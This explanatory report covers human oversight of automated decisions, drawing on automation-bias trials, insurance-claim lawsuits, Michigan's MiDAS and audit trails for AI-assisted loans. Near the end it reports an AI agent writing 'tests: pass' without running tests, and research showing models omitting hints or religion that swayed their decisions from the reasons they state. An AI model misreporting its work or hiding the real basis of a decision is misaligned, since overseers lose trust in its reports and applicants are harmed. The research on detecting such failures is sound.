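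The result also depends on which errors the institution plants. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made some of them wrong. Participants caught 82 per cent of misspelt numbers and about 77 per cent of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the rules of the task. An office that plants only typing mistakes will therefore get a score that overstates how well its reviewers catch errors. Robodebt's income averaging was closer to the kind of error that participants usually missed.

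The institution also needs two comparison sets. One contains correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The other contains files with the recommendation hidden, because people also miss errors when they work without software. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites trials in which scientific reviewers read papers with planted mistakes. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training helped only modestly. So a detection rate of 29 per cent shows that the review is weak, but the office can attribute the missed errors to the software only if its reviewers catch more when the recommendation is hidden.

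### Experiments on automation bias

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that companies automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the machine. Researchers running flight-simulator studies in the 1990s named the resulting habit *automation bias*. Green describes two forms of it: errors of omission, when people fail to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* puts the error rate among professional pilots in such studies at around 55 per cent, even when the information needed to catch the fault was available.

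One of the clearest recent measurements comes from a radiology study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, so expertise reduced the drop considerably but did not prevent it. The size of the drop may not carry over to practice, because the radiologists were not treating real patients and a hospital would soon stop using a product that was wrong in nearly a third of cases.

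*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that much of the apparent automation bias in studies comes from participants who had no reason to try. It counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine tested online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. The other four all tested experts on work that resembled their own.

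Two recent trials make that explanation look incomplete. In 2025 researchers in Pakistan gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the doctors given sound advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70 per cent of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT. The participants were experts doing something close to their own job. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

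The other trial concerns programmers who supervise AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed its tests, and sometimes passed them despite a hidden defect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident, because they ran general checks that could not have revealed the problem. Institutions that rely on activity logs or on asking reviewers whether they paid attention can miss this kind of failure, because a reviewer can open every document and sincerely report having been careful without ever looking at the part that was wrong.

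Evidence from real workplaces is thinner and more mixed. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. But he also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. An institution therefore cannot rely on a published trial to tell how often its own reviewers catch errors.

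Green goes further. He thinks most of the evidence shows that people cannot do what oversight policies ask of them, so the policies give false comfort and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for a bad system onto a junior employee. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify in writing both the algorithm and any planned human oversight, provide evidence that the oversight works, and obtain public approval. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, and the Allegheny result is a reason to let agencies try to meet it.

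### Remedies and their costs

The remedy with the best-known rationale is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the recommendation. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, psychologists' term for devices that interrupt the habit of accepting the first answer offered. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which surveys the trials, says that forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. It also cites a study in which three such devices did not reduce bias among 373 participants assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that in earlier research, users often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

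Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if doctors judge a case before or after seeing an AI's analysis, using 70 American doctors and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Doctors who judged first scored 75 per cent before they saw the analysis and 82 per cent afterwards. Doctors who saw it first scored 85 per cent. The gap between 82 and 85 could easily be chance, but the group that saw the AI first did clearly better, by 8.9 percentage points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. Among doctors who followed the instructions, judging first took 92 seconds longer per case. If the office with 40 reviewers needed the same extra time, its capacity would fall from 2,600 cases a day to about 2,070.

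These results do not show that judging first is a mistake. The AI alone scored higher than either group of doctors, though the difference was not statistically significant, and anyone who relies on good advice will do well. Judging first is meant to help people resist bad advice, but the trial provides little evidence on whether it does, because the researchers planted no errors. An institution that wants the highest average accuracy might reasonably choose a different order from one that wants an independent check.

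The trial also exposed a flaw in the design. Doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the system, which was supposed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of these cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. The doctor's answers had apparently influenced the model's. A reviewer who then sees the two agree will feel confirmed, even though the agreement partly reflects the reviewer's own answer. The institution can prevent this by finalising the model's recommendation before the reviewer starts and withholding the reviewer's answer from the model until both are recorded.

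Explanations, a popular remedy for overreliance on AI, have a poor record. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. The EDPS describes a 2021 study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which wrong recommendations with simple, limited explanations made their choices significantly less accurate. Better displays can also disappoint. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built an interface that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. The speed helps an office short of time, but the extra confidence could do harm.

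Beck and colleagues tested two features of the work. They offered half the participants a chance of a bonus for accuracy, which made no meaningful difference, although it was only £0.75 and went to the top tenth. They also required half the participants to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. This group let more errors through because they rejected fewer suggestions, but their overall accuracy did not suffer because they also rejected fewer correct ones. An institution worried about missed errors should still avoid making it more work to override a suggestion than to approve it, for instance by requiring a written reason to override but only a click to approve. They also found that people sceptical of AI were more accurate, so the choice of reviewers matters too.

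Using two reviewers is an older safeguard. The EDPS distinguishes between a second person who checks the first one's decision and two people who judge separately without seeing each other's answers. Separate judgments avoid the risk that the second reviewer trusts the first. They also halve capacity, so the office in the example could handle 1,300 cases a day. It would have to reserve separate judgments for cases where a mistake does the most harm.

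### Loss of skill

A reviewer who passes every test in the first year may not pass in the fifth. People learn to judge cases by handling them, and automation takes away most of that practice. The World Economic Forum article gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and gradually gets worse at noticing what a draft has left out. Overseers get less practice as the system improves, and the EU AI Act's duty to provide effective human oversight cannot by itself keep them competent.

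The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648. A drop of 6 percentage points within months is striking because all 19 doctors were experienced.

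The study does not prove that the AI caused the drop. The researchers observed ordinary practice and did not assign patients at random, so the patients examined without AI may have differed before and after its introduction, and the doctors may have been busier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have become less attentive without the highlighting, which would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The study also measured how well the doctors worked alone, not how well they caught the AI's mistakes. Its results are still a good reason for an institution to measure its own reviewers.

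Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports a related effect from his own research. People who used systems that gave direct answers relied on them more over time, and when the systems later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors. He recommends testing whether users can still detect failures after long exposure. A seeded-error test in the first month, when reviewers are alert and the software is new, may therefore give a better result than any later test.

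The usual remedy comes from aviation, where pilots regularly fly without the autopilot. An office can do the same by giving each reviewer a few cases a week without the software's recommendation. This takes some time, but the results also provide the comparison that a seeded-error test needs. If reviewers' unaided scores fall from one year to the next, the institution should give them more unaided practice before relying on them to catch the software's mistakes.

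## Checking who really decides an insurance claim

American health insurers commonly promise that a doctor will decide whether a treatment is *medically necessary*, meaning that the patient's condition justifies it. Policyholders are suing three of the largest insurers, Cigna, UnitedHealth and Humana, alleging that software made those decisions.

A claim usually starts at a clinic, where staff assign codes to the diagnosis and each test or procedure. The insurer's intake system records the claim and checks the codes. A nurse then screens it for medical necessity and passes doubtful claims to a *medical director*, a doctor on the insurer's payroll, who is supposed to read the records before signing a refusal. If the claim is refused, the patient gets a denial letter and can appeal, first to another doctor at the insurer and then to an outside reviewer. For expensive care, the insurer often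 decides before or during treatment.

Insurers automated intake and code checks long ago without much controversy, because checking for a missing code doesn't require a doctor. The lawsuits concern the next two roles, the medical-necessity review and the signature.

### Cigna's PxDx

In 2023, a joint investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described Cigna's system for reviewing claims, called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, developed it after Cigna hired him in 2010 to find savings. His team listed the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for each test or procedure, and the software marked a claim for refusal if its diagnosis was not on the list. Medical directors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and a former Cigna doctor said it took only 10 seconds to sign 50.

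Company documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, refused roughly 60,000 claims in one month, six times the number of documents the GMAC team leader signed a month in the robo-signing scandal. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled.

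The system changed which claims were worth refusing. Refusing a claim the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars in staff time, so Cigna had simply paid many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the system's list. It estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If reviewing each file had cost even $200, the reviews would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the refusals saved. Cigna added the test. The expense of a doctor's review had protected patients with small claims, though nobody would have thought to list this among the doctor's contributions.

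Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, filed one of the 60,000 claims that Dopke refused. His own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna called the test unnecessary. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he would probably have needed a test to document one. An outside doctor ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Few patients get that far, and Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

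Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, that it was incorrect to describe doctors as rejecting claims without examining them, and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody loses care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. In a later court filing, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

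Muney's better argument was that the list identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and that reading every file would mean hiring many more doctors. If the list is sound, a doctor may add little to most of these decisions. But then Cigna could have told customers that it used a list to decide, and taken responsibility for the list. Instead it kept the signatures, which suggested that someone had considered each patient.

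In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California considered whether a medical director who signs off on an algorithm's decision has made that decision. The plans said that a medical director would determine medical necessity, and Cigna argued that it complied because doctors used the system. Judge Dale Drozd held that the plans' plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Judges must assume at that stage that the policyholders' allegations are true, so he did not find that Cigna had actually decided claims this way.

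Three of the six policyholders could not pursue their legal claims about PxDx. Cigna submitted a sworn statement that it sends a distinctive letter whenever PxDx leads to a refusal, and that it had sent none to these three, who had no evidence to contradict it. A patient may therefore need the insurer's own records to prove which process refused an insurance claim.

The case is still far from trial. According to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, and the two sides were sharing witnesses with a similar case in Connecticut. They proposed a 29 October deadline for the policyholders to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

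### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

UnitedHealth's case concerns older people who leave hospital but still need rehabilitation or nursing. They have *Medicare Advantage* plans, which private insurers run as an alternative to the government's Medicare insurance. nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how much of this *post-acute care* the patient will need. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the insurance industry's practices, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that the tool's database covers about six million patients.

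An estimate like this can help with planning. The lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth treated it as a limit, applied it regardless of what patients' doctors recommended, and made employees follow it under threat of dismissal. Potter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days, which is less than five hours on a 20-day stay. If the target applied to each patient, staff could barely extend a stay when someone recovered slowly. If it applied to an average, they could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's.

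Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the lawsuit, was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, has said publicly that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and that physicians make the decisions to refuse coverage. In court, UnitedHealth has called it a "faulty premise" that the tool makes coverage determinations. Both sides could be partly right. A physician may have signed every refusal, while the prediction and the target determined which refusals physicians were given to sign. An investigator could test this by checking how often physicians kept patients in care beyond the predicted date, and what happened to employees who recommended doing so.

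### Why the contract claim survived

The Minnesota federal district court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (February 2025) dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides state law on the same subject. To decide whether using nH Predict was reasonable, Judge John Tunheim would have had to assess how insurers make coverage decisions, which federal rules already govern.

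The claim for breach of contract survived, along with a related claim that UnitedHealth had not dealt in good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care. The court needs only to compare UnitedHealth's conduct with those words to decide whether it kept that promise. Breach of contract is the only one of the three kinds of liability that doesn't require proof of carelessness or intent.

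The contract sentence is a narrow basis for accountability. UnitedHealth could remove it from future contracts, and new members could not bring the claim. The wording is also disputable, since "clinical services staff" might include the nurses and therapists who coordinate care. The company could win by showing that one of them decided, even if no physician read the file.

Medicare patients must normally complete four levels of appeal before they sue, and none of these patients had. Tunheim excused them because of allegations that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that reached the last stages so that no case ever got to court. If those allegations are true, the company was deciding which of its refusals could reach a judge.

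### What UnitedHealth had to hand over

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March settled a dispute over evidence. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins required UnitedHealth to produce:

- its policies and training materials for post-acute claims in skilled nursing facilities, going back to January 2017, before it adopted the tool;
- documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to supplant physicians' decisions;
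- records of the savings it expected on post-acute care when it bought naviHealth;
- performance, pay and disciplinary records for the care coordinators and medical directors who recommend post-acute care;
- records from its internal AI Review Board about nH Predict, and the names of the board's members;
- documents on government investigations of its use of AI in post-acute claims;
- the names of the staff who helped decide to end coverage for 300 members of the proposed class.

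Elkins refused to order UnitedHealth to produce the tool's source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines. She also refused requests for the company's overall revenue and profits, its internal investigations of other algorithms, and every naviHealth employee's disciplinary record. Refusing the source code makes sense for a contract claim, because the code would not show whether staff and physicians made the decisions, as UnitedHealth had promised. Even an accurate tool could have replaced them. Whether it did depends on what managers told them, how managers measured them and what happened when they disagreed with the tool.

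*Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* (Hilton) reports that the company got an extra month to comply. In the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the policyholders until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The parties have since argued about money. According to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), one measure of the loss is the extra amount that members paid for a plan in which people were supposed to review claims. UnitedHealth wants to argue that courts may not second-guess prices filed with a regulator, but the policyholders say it raised this defence too late.

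### Humana and the Senate report

Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer, also used nH Predict and has faced a similar lawsuit in Kentucky since December 2023. Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that claims of fraud, unjust enrichment, breach of contract and bad faith survived in that lawsuit. Mealey's *Judge* (2025) explains that they survived because they mostly concern whether the contract permitted AI in claims review. The Minnesota court had dismissed the unjust enrichment claim, so federal judges disagree on how far Medicare law bars such claims. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) shows that the parties were still exchanging documents in May.

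In October 2024, a Senate subcommittee's majority staff published its investigation of UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. The staff found that UnitedHealth refused 10.9 per cent of requests for post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. Elkins relied on this increase when she ordered the company to produce older documents. The timing fits the policyholders' account, but it does not prove that nH Predict caused the increase. Insurers relaxed their approval rules early in the pandemic, which may have made the 2020 figure unusually low. The refusal rate also does not show how many refusals were wrong.

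### The alleged 90 per cent error rate

News reports and social media posts often say that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. The figure comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that patients who appealed got more than 90 per cent of refusals reversed. Complaints about the tool also say that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal, but that figure does not appear to be specific to nH Predict, since PBS News Hour gives the same share for the 49 million denials that health insurers issued in 2021. According to figures Potter cites for all of Medicare Advantage, patients appealed about 12 per cent of refused requests in 2023 and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals.

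Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 refusals and every appeal reaches the right answer. The table shows what each pair of figures reveals.

| | 0.2% appeal, 90% win | 12% appeal, 80% win |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals appealed | 200 | 12,000 |
| Reversed, so wrong | 180 | 9,600 |
| Upheld, so right | 20 | 2,400 |
| Never appealed, so unknown | 99,800 | 88,000 |
| Lowest possible error rate | 0.18% | 9.6% |
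| Highest possible error rate | 99.98% | 97.6% |

The first pair of figures is compatible with almost any error rate. The error rate is 90 per cent only if the 99,800 patients who did not appeal had cases just as strong as the 200 who did. Their cases were probably weaker, because people are more likely to appeal when their doctor thinks the refusal is absurd. But some patients with the strongest cases may be too ill to appeal, or may die first.

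Appeals do not always reach the right answer either. An insurer may reverse a refusal because the doctor sent a missing document, or because paying is cheaper than arguing. It may also uphold a bad refusal, as Cigna did with van Terheyden's blood test.

To measure how often refusals are wrong, an investigator would draw a random sample from all refusals, including those that nobody appealed. Independent doctors would judge each case from the file as it stood when the claim was refused, without seeing the prediction or the insurer's decision. If they found 80 of 400 refusals wrong, the error rate would be 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 16 to 24 per cent. Such a sample is needed because seeded-error tests measure whether reviewers catch mistakes, not how many wrong refusals reach patients.

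In 2022 the US health department's inspector general did something similar, examining 250 refusals of prior authorisation that the 15 largest Medicare Advantage insurers had issued during one week of June 2019. Thirteen per cent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample covered all kinds of care and predates most of UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict, so the finding cannot settle the lawsuit. But it shows how much the error rate among all refusals can differ from the reversal rate among those appealed. An error rate of 13 per cent would still be serious, because most patients never appeal. In the first column of the table, it would mean 13,000 wrong refusals, of which appeals corrected 180.

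### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed its decisions in bulk instead of waiting for appeals, so Michigan has the kind of figure that the insurance cases lack. In October 2013 the agency introduced MiDAS, software that searched for benefit fraud, and it cut about a third of its staff at around the same time. When an employer's records differed from a claimant's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud. MiDAS sometimes created the discrepancy itself by spreading earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt did over a year. After a finding of fraud, the agency demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds to collect it.

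MiDAS made 40,195 findings with no human involvement before the agency stopped fully automated findings in 2015. The agency first reviewed 22,427 of these and found 93 per cent wrong; after it had reviewed them all, the figure was 85 per cent. Staff had some part in another 22,589 findings, of which 44 per cent were wrong. They may have prevented some errors, but the two groups of cases may also have differed from the start. Employees working from the software's accusations still made almost 10,000 wrong accusations, some possibly against the same person.

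The agency refunded about $21 million, but compensation for the harm took much longer. Claimants sued in September 2015, and the state argued that they were too late and could not claim damages for a breach of the state constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that they could claim such damages. That autumn, the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began. Meanwhile, many of those affected had lost savings, and some had gone bankrupt.

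### Whether the rules require a signature or a judgment

Legislators have mostly responded to cases like these by requiring a clinician to make the decision. The rules differ on whether the clinician must also consider the individual patient.

| Rule | What it requires before a refusal | Signature or judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage regulations | Review by a physician or other suitable professional, based on the patient's history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes | Judgment |
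| California, since January 2025 | A decision by a clinician competent in the issue, who considers the patient's history and circumstances | Judgment |
| Arizona, since July 2026 | Individual review by a medical director, who must use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation | Judgment, most explicitly |
| Texas, since September 2025 | No automated system may make the decision, even in part | A human decision, with little on how to reach it |
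| Nebraska, since January 2026 | AI may not be the only basis for the refusal | A signature might be enough |

Medicare's regulator explained in 2024 that its rules let an insurer use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but not end coverage based on that prediction alone. The insurer must look at the patient's actual condition. If UnitedHealth used nH Predict as the policyholders allege, it broke this rule. But a patient who wants to enforce the rule has to go through the Medicare appeals process, which Tunheim found might be futile.

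Courts can also find that a rule requires someone to exercise judgment, even when it seems to require only a signature. Under an older California law, only a competent clinician may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement. Judge Drozd disagreed, and added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

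None of the rules in the table sets a minimum review time or requires insurers to measure their doctors' review capacity, so a regulator would have to prove poor judgment from logs and staffing figures. State laws also have limited reach. Medicare law overrides them for Medicare Advantage, and federal employee benefits law shields employers from them if they pay their workers' claims themselves. Most Americans insured through a job are covered by such employers.

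Medicare is extending software-assisted review to its traditional programme, which had required little prior authorisation. Its WISeR trial began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to last six years. Technology companies use AI and other tools to review requests for selected services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and certain nerve stimulators. Only a licensed clinician may refuse a request, but the companies earn a share of the spending they avert, so the clinician works for a business that gains from refusals. Medicare adjusts the payments for quality and lets doctors resubmit requests as often as they like. Resubmission should help patients whose doctors persist, but it does not make the first review independent.

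Neither of two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would require more judgment from the reviewer. The Seniors Deserve SMARTER Care Act would end WISeR. The Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act would make Medicare Advantage insurers process requests electronically and report how many they refuse and how many they later approve on appeal. Regulators could use those figures to spot unusual insurers, but insurers would still not have to check a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

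## Keeping records that can settle a dispute

People who dispute a refused claim or loan usually depend on records that the institution designed and keeps. An *audit trail* is the set of records that lets an outsider, such as an ombudsman or a judge, reconstruct a decision. It should show what the institution decided, which inputs it used, which version of the model ran, what instructions the model had, who authorised this use of it, who could have stopped the decision, and what that person saw.

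Ordinary logs record only part of what is needed to settle a dispute. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that they mainly record system events such as inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions. They tend to leave out where authority passed from one party to another, when a person had a chance to step in, and who was responsible for the final decision. Disputes often depend on these points, which is why the court in the UnitedHealth case ordered the company to hand over training materials and disciplinary records but not source code.

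### A record of one refused loan

Suppose an AI agent reads an applicant's payslip, a model scores the application, and an underwriter approves the refusal. The payslip shows a monthly income of $3,900, but the agent enters $2,900. A good record of the decision might look like this:

| Field | Example entry | Ordinary logs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and time | Refused a $9,000 loan at 14:07 on 3 March | Included |
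| Inputs | Payslip, bank statements and credit file, as they stood that day | Included |
| Steps taken | Agent read the payslip and entered $2,900; model estimated a 14 per cent risk of default | Included |
| Model versions | Exact versions of the scoring model and of the agent's language model | Included |
| Instructions | Full text of the agent's prompt; version 17 of the lending policy | Policy version often missing |
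| Authority | Head of lending approved this process on 12 January, for loans under $10,000, for one year | Often missing |
| Who could stop it | Underwriter on duty, until the letter went out | Often missing |
| What that person saw | One-page summary giving income as $2,900, with no link to the payslip; open for 40 seconds | Often missing |
| Independent check | None; the agent checked its own reading | Often missing |
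| Owner of the decision | Head of lending | Often missing |
| Challenge and repair | Case number on the applicant's letter; name of the reviewer; power to reopen the application | Often missing |

An ombudsman who saw only the included fields would find a misread payslip, a score that followed correctly from the misreading, and an underwriter's approval, so the underwriter would look careless. The other fields show that the underwriter could not have caught the mistake from the summary, and that the head of lending had approved a process in which nobody compared the agent's figure with the payslip.

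### Approvals that look the same

An approval produces the same log entry whether or not the underwriter read the file. Recording which documents the underwriter opened would reveal payslips that went unchecked, but the underwriter may have opened a payslip without reading it. An ombudsman could learn more by combining the log with the office's latest results from tests that plant deliberate errors in files.

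Entries that software writes about its own work need similar caution. Romanchuk and Bondar give a schematic example of a program that searches an AI agent's output for the words "tests: pass" and treats the tests as done. The agent may have written those words without running anything. A loan agent could likewise write "income verified" without checking. The record should therefore name the source of each entry and point to the evidence for it, such as a reply from the employer.

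### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many language models write a *chain of thought*, a text that works step by step towards an answer. A bank can store this text as a substitute for the underwriter's testimony only if the text is *faithful*, meaning that it accurately reflects what influenced the answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that mattered, and unsound if it cites one that did not.

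Researchers often look for omissions in a model's reasoning by asking it a multiple-choice question, then asking again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites a 2025 evaluation in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young ran similar tests on 12 models with publicly available weights and got rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. These figures are uncertain, because three ways of judging the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

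A bank that keeps only a model's final answer may throw away the more informative text. Using a keyword search, Young found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' thinking texts, but in only 28.6 per cent of the answers they showed to users. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had swayed a model and found that the thinking text and the answer diverged in 55.4 per cent of them.

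In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on synthetic loan applications, hiring and university admissions. They changed one feature of an application at a time, looking for features that shifted the decisions without appearing among the stated reasons, and found some in every model. In one example, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one version and said good credit outweighed the same ratio in the other. Over 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped.

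Some of these factors may be legitimate even though the model didn't mention them, and an edit can change more about an application than the researchers intended. An average shift of 3.7 points cannot show that religion decided any particular case. Rerunning the disputed application with that sentence changed would provide much better evidence.

There is also evidence in favour of models' explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They had other models make such predictions with and without the explanation, and measured how much of the possible improvement it delivered:

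gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30 per cent of the possible improvement. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. Models' own explanations helped more than explanations that other models wrote for them. But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

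A model's stored explanation of a decision is a useful lead for an investigator but poor proof of how the decision was made. The record should label it as the model's own account and keep it separate from the results of reruns.

### Questioning a model after its retirement

Borrowers' lawyers exposed robo-signing by questioning a signatory under oath about how he worked. A model can't be questioned that way, but an investigator can rerun the same decision a thousand times with one fact changed, which isn't possible with an employee. In the loan example, the investigator could enter the correct income and see within seconds whether the misread payslip caused the refusal.

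Repeating a decision exactly requires the same model, instructions and inputs. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, point out that it also requires the same software settings, and that the repeats must run one at a time on an otherwise idle server, because processing several requests together slightly alters the arithmetic. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the bank can usually only repeat the decision many times and report how often each result occurs. If the vendor has withdrawn that version, the bank may not be able to run it at all. If the bank asked the newer version why the old one refused the loan, it would get a plausible explanation from a different system.

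A bank that runs its own model can archive a copy. One that rents a model can negotiate access to old versions for as long as customers can bring claims. If it can't get that access, it can rerun a sample of refusals with changed facts before the vendor retires the model and keep the results, although the sample will rarely include a case that someone later disputes.

### Observing a system and making it answer

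Developers describe what AI agents do much more fully than they describe what happens when the agents get something wrong. Shi and DiFranzo examined 46 research papers and 17 other public documents, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks, and recorded how clearly each described the functions needed for accountability.

| Function | Clearly visible | Partly visible | Unclear or absent |
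|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring traces | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| A pause before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 16 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 22 |
| Recovery from a wrong action | 2 | 38 | 22 |
| A way to contest the action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

(The rows for pauses, validation and recovery each leave out one document to which the function did not apply.)

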